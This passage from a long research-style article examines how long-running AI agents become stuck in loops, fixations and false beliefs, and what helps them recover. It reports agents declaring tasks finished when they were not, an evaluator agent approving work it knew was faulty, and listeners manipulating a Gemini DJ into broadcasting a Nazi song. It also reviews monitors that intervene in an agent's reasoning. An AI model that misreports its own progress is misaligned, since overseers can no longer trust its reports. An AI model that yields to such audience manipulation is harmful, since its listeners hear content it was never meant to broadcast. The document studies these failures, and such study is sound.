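The stations' improvements can't be assigned to one cause because several changes came close together. Every model replacement in the spring came within a few weeks of the new scaffold, and by the middle of May the agents also had a public audience and a telephone. Andon Labs introduced the scaffold because it blamed the old one for weak business results, and seems to have changed models mainly to keep the comparison current. None of these changes was meant as treatment, so the improvements count as spontaneous. A station that kept its old model when the others changed would help isolate the effect of the new models. A cleaner test would start two copies of the new model on the same day and give only one of them the old station's history, schedule and music.

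The earlier Grok replacement is more useful here because the catchphrases continued under the new model, so replacement was not enough that time. The changes that preceded recoveries on the other stations may each have worked only in combination with something else, such as a clean schedule or a different loop of tasks.

### When people began to listen

The public launch on 14 May changed the stations' surroundings more than any of the earlier replacements, because thousands of people tuned in. If the agents had been repeating themselves because they had no audience, the repetition should have declined once listeners began to write, phone and pay. Shimabukuro describes the months of repetition and then the arrival of the audience, but gives no count of catchphrases before and after, so the figures for July can't confirm a decline.

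People did stay longer with some agents. By 7 July the Claude station had 41% of all listening time, with an average session of 18.5 minutes and $2,662 in revenue. It often acknowledged particular listeners and had developed a warmer style. The GPT station, which had been the steadiest over the winter, engaged less with its audience and came third. But a popular DJ may still repeat itself, and listeners may have come for the oddity. Several of those who stayed for "All Blues" admitted that they had.

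Listeners also gave the agents new things to fixate on. Someone paid the Grok station one dollar, and the agent treated the payment as a major sponsorship and mentioned the donor 131 times. Other listeners persuaded the Gemini agent to change languages and, once, to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it then apologised. Listeners supply the outside information that the agents had lacked, but much of it comes from people who enjoy seeing a DJ misbehave. The Grok agent had apparently escaped one loop at a listener's suggestion, but it kept falling into others, and Andon Labs eventually paused the station.

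## How an agent's own earlier text keeps a breakdown going

The radio agents wrote most of what they read, as does any agent that receives little outside information. A language model learns in training to predict how a text continues, so it tends to continue in the same way as the text before it. After three hundred messages of complaint, it is likely to write another, even if it would reason well about the same facts in a fresh chat. This tendency is called self-conditioning, and researchers have measured it in tests much simpler than running a shop.

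### From repeated sentences to repeated mistakes

Language models showed this effect before they were used as agents. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a language model the same sentence up to 100 times and measured the probability it assigned to each word of the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. This happened even with sentences of randomly chosen words, but the effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, which are the kind it generates. Simple imitation of the training text can't explain the effect, because only 0.02% of sentences in that text, an extract of Wikipedia, repeat the one before.

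Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed that mistakes can reinforce themselves too. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this first test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

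Either the growing text or the earlier mistakes could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history was all correct, but did worse the more wrong answers it contained. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited wrong totals can't explain the drop. Larger models coped better with long text but were still vulnerable to their own errors.

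Earlier wrong answers did not make reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, less accurate. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward pushes such models more toward success at the task than toward a likely continuation of the text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

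This protection evidently has limits, since o3-mini, a reasoning model, still spent 1,300 messages typing tool calls as ordinary text in Vending-Bench. One likely difference is that the addition test gives the model a reliable dictionary at every turn, so it can ignore nearly everything it has written. A shop agent has no such dictionary and relies on its own record of what it checked and when to know about its parcels. If that record is wrong, careful reasoning may only help the agent justify the wrong conclusion.

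Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which other researchers had annotated. They estimate that self-conditioning contributed to roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. The estimates are rough because they come from searching the annotations for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it lacked the information to avoid it.

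### When reasoning goes in circles

Reasoning models can also get stuck repeating text within a single answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 answers per problem at each of several temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. An answer counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 units of text appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion version in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping.

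OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in only 4%. So the student didn't learn to loop by copying its teacher. It also looped far more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Pipis and colleagues explain this by how a model divides its probability among steps it can't distinguish. Suppose that the training data contain the useful next step 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the useful step from four wrong ones gives each of the five 14%, so going back becomes the most likely single choice, and the same thing happens at the next attempt.

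A loop becomes harder to leave as it continues, because the model assigns a higher probability to repeating itself. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small model trained to find paths through a graph. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model's probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed about level. A few repetitive documents in a model's training data might therefore be enough to cause self-conditioning.

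But self-conditioning doesn't account for all of the looping. In another of their experiments, the model kept returning to the same five-way junction and always took its first choice. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though the model never took that option and so never read that it had. Some of the persistence must come from the weights. This fits the radio stations, where Gemini 3.1 Pro soon dropped a template that Gemini 3 Flash had kept for 84 days. Pipis and colleagues also switched models on one looping answer from the small student model. They gave the teacher the text just before the final loop, and it made progress.

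Exact repetition can also be a late symptom. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of DeepSeek and Qwen models on arithmetic and recursive problems, reports that loops set in abruptly and that the models repeat ideas before they repeat any words. Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails to its supplier only reached the stage of repeating ideas. Each had a new deadline and a new sum of money, so a check for repeated text would have missed most of the problem.

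### The same line as a pattern and as a record

An agent might repeat an action because it is copying its earlier text, or because it has misunderstood what happened. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated these two causes in six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Each model read a history in which it had just made a faulty tool call and received an error message. The probability of choosing the same faulty call from four candidate actions rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and the text of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect.

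In *DeLoop*, by contrast, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) seem to have found that an agent is less likely to repeat a tool call when the record of that call stays in its history. They took 300 histories of an agent running on Qwen3-8B, stopped each just before the next action, and deleted the record of the latest tool call from one of two copies. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it.

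The two results are compatible because the calls came from different sources. Gumaan made up faulty calls that the models were unlikely to write, so putting one into the history gave them a new pattern to copy. The Qwen agent had chosen its own call, so deleting the record put it back in a situation where it was likely to make the same call. A line in the history is both a pattern that the model may continue and a record of what it has already done, and the agent loses both when the line drops out of the context.

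This helps explain why shortening the history can make agents more repetitive. In their main test, Chen and colleagues defined a loop as a repeated tool call that returned the same result as before. The Qwen agent looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, in 57.3% when the scaffold summarised the history every time it passed 4,096 tokens, and in 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Looping also nearly tripled under compression with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect isn't confined to small models. Keeping the record doesn't always prevent repetition, however, since in a quarter of the compressed runs the Qwen agent repeated a call that it could still read word for word.

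Copying also fails to explain an experiment by Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They rewrote the history of agents that had saved a wrong value, so that the agents appeared to have saved the right one, but they left the saved value itself unchanged. The share of remaining items that the agents got right fell from 50% to 44%, when it should have risen if models mainly copied what they read. One possible reason is that the agents used the history to decide what was left to do, and the rewritten history showed this item as finished.

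Agents can also recognise a mistake and carry on with it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to judge what agents did after their first mistake. In 38.5% of runs the agent's reasoning never mentioned the error, but in 72.6% the agent kept acting without correcting it. If both figures cover the same runs, in at least a third of them the agent mentioned the error and still didn't correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same with its waiting messages in the AI Village. In the game tested in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 noticed in one run that it was going in a loop and finished the task, but in another run it kept making the same choice.

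### False goals in a Pokémon game

In the addition test, each mistake appears in one place, but a working agent copies its conclusions into goals, plans and summaries, which can remain after the turns they came from are gone. Google described an example in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model that later had so much trouble in the Village. An outside developer set up an agent, Gemini Plays Pokémon, to play Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the scaffold replaced the list of actions with a summary, according to the extract in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). The agent also kept three main goals and several lesser ones. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context and tried to point out errors.

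At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro several times came to believe that it needed the Tea, which doesn't exist in the original, and spent many hours looking for it.

Google calls the worst cases "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game got into many parts of the agent's context, including its goals and summary, and could take a very long time to undo. The agent would then pursue impossible goals or repeat the same false statement. It once planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. Google doesn't say how many turns these episodes lasted or what ended them.

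When an agent's context contains several copies of a false belief, correcting one may not help. If the agent sees on the screen that a shop has no Tea, its goals still include finding some, and the next summary will probably mention the search. Summarising every 100 turns removes the original mistake but restates the conclusion drawn from it. Guidance Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but Google lists it as one of the causes of these fixations. It read the same context as the player, so it may have accepted the false goal as part of the situation. By contrast, the agents in the Village that talked Gemini out of its belief in a hostile adversary had their own separate histories.

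The Tea quest also shows that a breakdown can have a source outside the context. Gemini knew about the item from its training and could have invented the same quest again after a complete reset. For a second run, the developer told the agent to disregard what it knew about the game and play as a complete newcomer. This prevented several false beliefs, though Google suspects it also deprived the agent of some useful knowledge.

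An agent's errors can also spread through its later work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or half-finished code as if it were correct, and patch the results instead of checking the assumption behind them. In the runs that Pakhomov and colleagues drew on, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, the environment still held a wrong value, although a tool had confirmed that the value was saved.

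### A simple model with two states

A little arithmetic shows why such a state can persist and then end quickly. What follows is an illustration with a formula chosen for simplicity, and its numbers don't describe any real agent. Suppose every turn in the context window is either broken or sensible, and let x be the share of broken ones. The chance that the next turn is broken is

g(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

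The formula squares the ratio of broken turns to sensible ones to get the odds that the next turn is broken, so a ratio of 4 to 1 gives odds of 16 to 1.

| Share of broken turns in the window | Chance that the next turn is broken | What the share tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.997 | rise |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | rise |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | rise |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | go either way |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | fall |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | fall |

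An agent above one half tends towards complete breakdown and an agent below it tends towards health, so one half is the tipping point between these two states.

Each new turn pushes the oldest one out of the agent's window. If 80 of the window's 100 turns are broken, and the old turn is typical of the window, it has an 80% chance of being broken, but its replacement has a 94% chance. By the time the whole window has been replaced, the agent is slightly worse. Turnover does even more harm at the start of a breakdown, because the first turns to be dropped are the sensible ones from before it began. Claude 3.5 Haiku's dispute with its supplier continued in this way after its entire window had been replaced several times.

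Below the tipping point, the same turnover helps the agent recover. If 30 of the 100 turns in the window are broken, 30% of the turns leaving it are broken but only 16% of the new ones are, so the broken share falls. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that a shorter window improved accuracy in their addition test. There, the model needed only the latest total, and errors could drop out of the window while correct answers remained. That result is a poor guide to how a shorter window would affect an agent whose every message is a complaint.

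Text from outside can move the agent across the tipping point, if there is enough of it. Suppose 30 sensible turns from outside enter the window with 80 broken turns, and push out 30 typical old ones. That leaves 56 broken turns, and the agent slides back into its breakdown. With 40 outside turns, 48 broken ones are left and the agent tends to recover. A steady supply works similarly. If 15% of all new turns are sensible ones from outside, the window can stay 80% broken for good. At 20% the broken state can no longer sustain itself, and the share of broken turns falls towards zero. (The exact threshold is about 17%.)

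Outside text can help end a breakdown only if it differs from the breakdown. In a stuck Vending-Bench run, the scaffold's reminders may have made up half of all messages. If they had worked like sensible turns, they would have ended every breakdown, so they evidently had almost no effect. A second agent may not help either. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept the repetition going, much like the two shop agents that chatted all night about eternal transcendence.

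A partner with different habits can have more effect. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A model debating a copy of itself ended up in its own typical style, whatever the topic. With a different partner, it moved towards the partner's style. GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence and Claude Haiku 4.5 was hard to influence, so a realistic version of the two-state model would need a different tipping point for each language model.

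Even random disturbance may weaken a loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a model controlling a robot on a puzzle got into fewer loops when the experimenters made its observations less reliable, and that trials with fewer loops succeeded more often. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that an agent needs to respond to something other than its own pattern.

The two-state model also suggests why a recovery can look sudden. The broken share of the window may fall steadily, but the chance of another broken turn drops mostly in the middle of that decline. As the share falls from 0.95 to 0.8, the chance falls only from 0.997 to 0.94, so someone reading the agent's messages would notice no improvement. As the share falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance drops from 0.94 to 0.16.

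Some real recoveries were faster than the formula predicts. For an agent with a window of 100 turns whose share of broken turns has just fallen past the tipping point, to 0.45, the formula predicts another two or three hundred turns before that share falls to a tenth. Grok 4 stopped pressing Enter within three minutes of a single message, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped believing in its adversary in about nine minutes. Either such a message has as much effect as dozens of ordinary turns, or the agent judged its content instead of adding it to an average. The formula also treats a delivery notice and a poem as equally useful if both are sensible. It fits repetitive breakdowns better than false beliefs, because one well-understood fact can end a false belief.

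The formula has another flaw: it implies that an agent whose window contains only broken turns can never write a sensible one. Real models always have some chance of doing so, and how long an agent would take to escape by luck is a separate calculation. But isolated sensible turns have little effect either in the formula or in real models. At the Gemini radio station, roughly one announcement in a hundred departed from the template, and with a broken share of 0.99, the formula predicts that such a departure has almost no effect on what comes next.

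Other research supports sharp changes, though mostly in how agents break down rather than how they recover. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that agents in three test environments kept track of their task reliably until a small increase in difficulty made them lose track of it altogether. The difficulty at which this happened differed between models. The tests don't show whether an agent recovers when the task gets easier again.

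### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring results in *Drift No More?*. They asked models to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points, while further instructions pushed them to be conversational or add a personal anecdote. They also had models play customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that served as the standard. The difference, measured as KL divergence, fluctuated around a level that depended on the model rather than continuing to grow.

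They describe this as a balance between random disturbances and a restoring force. To estimate the force, they fitted a straight line,

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence.

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a lower one, and the process settles at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. This fell to 17.6 when the model was reminded of the goal, but for Llama 3.1 70B the level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

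The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than the negative slopes suggest. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw, a lower value would also tend to follow a high one, and the slope b would be −1. Without reminders, the estimates for the three models were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. So the data support a stable level, but they don't show that anything pulls the models back to it. The runs also lasted only eight to ten turns, too short for breakdowns that take hundreds of messages to develop.

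The two accounts may partly describe different failures. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) distinguishes looping, where an agent keeps returning to the same arguments, from drifting, where it gradually leaves the task. Dongre and colleagues studied drifting. A model that has become too chatty still receives a new request each turn, which in the two-state model is a large supply of outside text.

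The two accounts make different predictions where both apply. If an agent has a single stable level of performance, any push away from it wears off, so a reminder helps only for a while and a spell of nonsense should fade without help. A lasting recovery would require a change in that level, for example through a new model. If an agent has two stable states, the effect of a weak push wears off but that of a strong one lasts, and two identical agents can behave differently for a long time because their histories differ.

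The evidence from these cases is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro went back to blaming software bugs after every correction, as an agent that settles at a single poor level would. The vending agent on Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to explain that way, because it recovered without a change in its model or instructions. But nobody knows how long it kept selling, so its recovery could have been a brief departure from a poor level.

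A direct test would start many copies of one agent from histories with different shares of broken turns, then let them run without intervention until new text had replaced the contents of their context windows several times. The copies should become more alike if the agent tends toward a single level of broken turns, and should separate into a broken group and a healthy one if it has two stable states. Sinha and colleagues prepared histories of this kind, but they measured accuracy at fixed turns, not whether the models later recovered.

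A similar experiment on groups of agents did find two states. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents chose between two opinions while a few stubborn agents always argued for one side. As the experimenters changed the number of stubborn agents, the group kept its majority opinion up to a critical point, then switched abruptly. Two groups with the same members could hold opposite opinions, depending on which side had influenced them earlier, and a group could keep its new opinion after the stubborn agents had left. A single agent can conform only to its own past messages, but if these affect it in the same way, a short intervention could have a lasting effect if it were strong enough.

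## Experiments on resetting context, rewriting memory and prompting from outside

Researchers have tested most of the changes that happened to these agents by accident. They have deleted a model's earlier replies, replaced its history with a summary, corrected its notes and had a second model interrupt it. Comparing runs of the same task with and without each change shows its effect. But most of these tasks last only a few turns, and none started with an agent that had closed its shop or declared itself human.

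### Removing the earlier conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user explains a task bit by bit. They took 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing a function or solving a school maths problem, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. A simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then revealed at most one more fact per turn. The model could try an answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the user had no more facts to reveal.

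When the 15 models received an instruction piece by piece, they scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their score when they got all the pieces in a single list, so splitting the text accounted for little of the drop. The main problem was that the models guessed missing facts, proposed a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after later facts contradicted it. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task also more than doubled, and it was still about 30 points for the two models tested at temperature 0.

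In another test, the user restated every fact at the end of the conversation. This gave the model the same information as the single list, but the earlier conversation was still in its context.

| Model | All facts in one list, no earlier conversation | Conversation, then all facts restated | Conversation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 76.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 66.5 | 50.4 |

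Restating the facts recovered about half of the loss. The rest, 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini, seems to come from keeping the old conversation in the context, even though that conversation had given the models extra chances to answer correctly. Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new chat when one goes wrong and to put all the requirements in a single message.

Newer models also do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with the facts in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 lost 16 points after its first answer, though follow-up questions may simply be harder. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost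 in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92–100% of theirs.

Liu and colleagues attribute these failures more to misunderstanding between user and model than to the model's ability. A simulated user who doesn't object to a wrong guess seems to have accepted it. They added a second model that rewrites the scattered requests as one clear instruction, which raised GPT-4o mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9%. But the first model answers that instruction without seeing its earlier replies, so the test can't separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of removing the history.

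The harm could also come from the length of the conversation. To test this, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 150 real conversations and had a language model look for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies, such as a false fact or code for the wrong method. It flagged 14% of turns. They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases of the three most common kinds of error disappeared. This result was partly guaranteed, because a model is unlikely to repeat a false fact that has been removed, but it suggests that length alone doesn't cause these errors. In one case GPT-5.2 noticed the unrelated text and apologised for it, as if it had written it.

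*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a finer-grained test in which experimenters repeatedly reran the last turn with and without each of 111 passages from a model's own replies. The average passage made almost no difference, but 16 raised or lowered accuracy by 25 points or more, when about nine would be expected to do so by chance. If a few passages account for most of the lost accuracy, an agent could improve suddenly when one of them leaves its context.

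The experimenters also found that a model can recover with all its mistakes still in the conversation, apparently if the correction is clear enough. A separate model wrote out what the user wanted and where the earlier replies had gone wrong. The scaffold either added this analysis to the conversation or started a new one based on it. Adding it raised GPT-5.4's average score from 60.4% to 77.0%, and starting again raised it to 77.2%. The two methods were almost as close with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, but starting again had a clearer advantage with GPT-5 mini on programming tasks.

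Deleting the model's messages can also severely reduce performance. In a customer-service test, agents diagnosed phone faults by running checks with tools. Three models solved between 68% and 79% of the cases with their full history but none when their own side of it was deleted, because this also removed the results of the checks. Without those results, the agents repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

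These results make it more plausible that an agent could recover because old turns left its context, provided that it hadn't kept repeating the mistake. They also make it plausible that an email or a colleague's message could prompt recovery while the old turns remain. But a sliding window removes only the oldest text, whereas most of these experiments removed all the model's replies at once. In the chat experiments, the user's messages also always contained every fact the model needed. An agent in its third week has standing instructions that describe its job, but they don't include current facts, such as whether a parcel has arrived.

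### Starting again from a summary

A new session needs some record of the work so far, and that record can carry the error across. Anthropic's engineers found that resets stopped Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early when compaction did not, but they were reporting what worked in their own projects. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* has a controlled comparison, in which GPT-5.4 mini wrote database queries at the end of 107 conversations like Laban and Hayashi's.

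| What the model read | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary | 53.3%, and 47.7% in a repeat |
| The user's messages only | 69.2% |
| A new start from a specification rebuilt from the user's messages | 75.7% |

For the new start, a separate model read only the user's messages and wrote a specification of what the user wanted. It then compared the earlier replies with this specification. If it found a problem, the scaffold discarded the conversation and kept only the specification, a note of what had been right so far, and the user's latest message.

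The faithful summaries didn't help at all. The model that wrote them had instructions to preserve the content, not to look for errors, and it pointed out no errors in 340 summaries. Compaction in working agents has a similar aim. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems, and most of them include instructions to record decisions and next steps. After compaction, an agent can't tell a plan it made up from a fact its tools established. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) lists six kinds of summary error behind failed runs, including premature commitment and distorted facts.

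Results also depend on whether the model that writes the new record can see the earlier replies. When it could, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths, compared with 60% for no intervention, and from 53% to 11% on programming tasks. Telling the model to consider only the user's requirements did not close the gap. These were small, single trials, but they cast doubt on Laban and Hayashi's suggestion to ask the lost model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste its answer into a new chat. Users would probably do better to copy their own messages.

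Short summaries can still be useful when the conversation contains no serious mistake. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the new answers were often better than with the full text, which models tended to rehash. A one-sentence summary leaves out most of the wording that a model might copy, but it can include a mistaken belief such as "the supplier has cheated us".

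*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared agents at the same point in a task when given a summary of their history, a history with the oldest text removed, or the complete record. Agents with a summary more often kept acting when they should have stopped. A summary full of next steps might therefore restart an agent that has given up, but it would encourage Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was already sending demands to its supplier, to send another.

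A reset can also create a new false belief. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside summary of a 2025 post by Anthropic's engineers, describes coding agents that began a new session, saw that some of the work was done and declared the whole project finished. The reset had removed their memory of what remained to be done along with their memory of earlier mistakes.

Compaction is therefore unlikely to cure a false belief unless the summary happens to omit it. It could more easily end a verbal fixation, since a short summary can't contain hundreds of repetitions of a catchphrase. Both outcomes are more likely over weeks than in these experiments, because a long-running agent may go through compaction many times. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now compact routinely, well before the window is full.

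### Correcting or deleting stored notes

False information in an agent's memory notes can also survive a reset. *StateWise* (2026) tested 150 cases in which the agent's task depended on one stored record. With the correct record, agents reached the right outcome in 80.7% of cases. Deleting the record removed the misleading information but didn't supply what the agent needed, and agents then reached the right outcome in 45.3% of cases, only modestly more than with a false record.

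*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) compared several ways to repair a faulty memory. Without any repair, no agent recovered. Deleting the notes an agent had retrieved led to recovery in 34% of cases, wiping its whole memory in 41%, and having a language model judge what needed repair in 77%. This last method took several times as much computation as wiping the whole memory, but it deleted fewer good notes.

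In one case, a travel assistant relapsed after a successful correction. It had stored a memory that belonged to a different user, and a summary of flight preferences drew on that memory. The language model repaired the immediate answer but missed the summary, so the error came back. Another method deleted the summary but missed the original memory. The repair lasted only when it dealt with both the memory and the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes in the AI Village might have had the same problem, with older entries still assuming a theory that it had retracted in a new one.

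An agent may follow a false note in its memory even after working out the right answer. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 61, but it treated the link as a rule and doubled the answer to 122.

This evidence supports Petersson's suspicion that Claudius's note about the security meeting helped it recover. The note replaced the claim to be human with another account, and in the experiments replacement worked much better than deletion. But the experimenters inserted true information, while Claudius's new account was right only about its being an AI. The experiments also used records that the task required, such as a user's preferences. An agent doesn't need a note about a hostile adversary to play a text adventure, so losing such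 a note when it shortens its memory could help more than the 45.3% figure suggests. But after months of work, the agent may have copied the claim into plans, summaries and messages to colleagues, and it would have to lose or correct those too.

### Outside warnings and the word "Wait"

A message from outside may work partly because it comes from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

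blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error) / (success after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its success rate when an error is its own instead of a user's. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

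Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary instruction data contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while the data used to train reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

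Adding "Wait" and attributing an error to an outside speaker seem to help models correct it through different mechanisms. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that differed between the model's own errors and the user's. Shifting this pattern towards its form for user errors made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Adding "Wait" also increased correction but hardly changed the pattern.

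The effect of "Wait" makes recovery by chance more plausible, since a model can write that word unprompted. It also suggests that the reminder in Vending-Bench achieved so little because it neither contradicted the agent's belief nor prompted the agent to reconsider it. But the errors Tsui tested were easy to spot, and most were artificial. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, still blamed its computer for months. An agent in that position has to check its belief against external evidence as well as doubt itself.

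The Cognitive Companion, a monitor built by Khan and Khan, automatically inserts advice into a model's context when the model's reasoning seems to loop, drift or stall. In one version, the same language model assesses the latest three steps at every second step, which added about 11% to the running time. The other version uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, so it needs no extra call to the model. Khan and Khan trained the probe on only 35 examples, labelled by the first version.

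In the first trial, on the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the monitor intervened once and the overlap in wording between consecutive steps fell by 52%. The main experiment used six tasks, with three six-step runs of each task per condition. The table shows the change in quality as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means quality was higher with the monitor.

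| Task | Language model as monitor | Probe as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Start-up design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |

Khan and Khan conclude that monitors help on open-ended and loop-prone tasks but can do harm on structured ones. Their results don't clearly support this. They class both the liar paradox and the Ship of Theseus (whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced) as loop-prone, but the monitor helped with one and hurt with the other. Some of the averages they give by task type also don't match the results in their table. For the language-model monitor on structured tasks they report −0.29, but the two results in the table average about −0.03. Across all six tasks, the language-model monitor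 barely changed quality and didn't reduce repetition. In some runs the monitor never intervened, yet quality was as good as or better than without it, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. The model also graded its own work. Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study.

A monitor that gathers its own evidence seems more promising. Anthropic's engineers asked a single agent to build a program for making video games, and the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. Three agents, including a planner and an evaluator, produced a working version at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would, so it didn't depend on the builder's account. But early versions of the evaluator found real faults, decided they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineers had to revise its instructions several times.

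This supports the view that the network tests mattered when other agents talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its belief in an adversary. Khan and Khan's runs ended after six steps and Tsui's after a single answer, so they don't show how long the benefit of a warning lasts. Grok 4 was looping again within days of getting advice from other agents.

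## How often agents recover, and how recovery can be measured

The share of broken agents that recover is still unknown. Most published cases are anecdotes, and people tend to publish the strange or funny ones, so an agent that goes wrong and is back at work twenty messages later is less likely to be reported. Backlund and Petersson write only that derailed Vending-Bench agents rarely recover.

### Recovery from smaller mistakes

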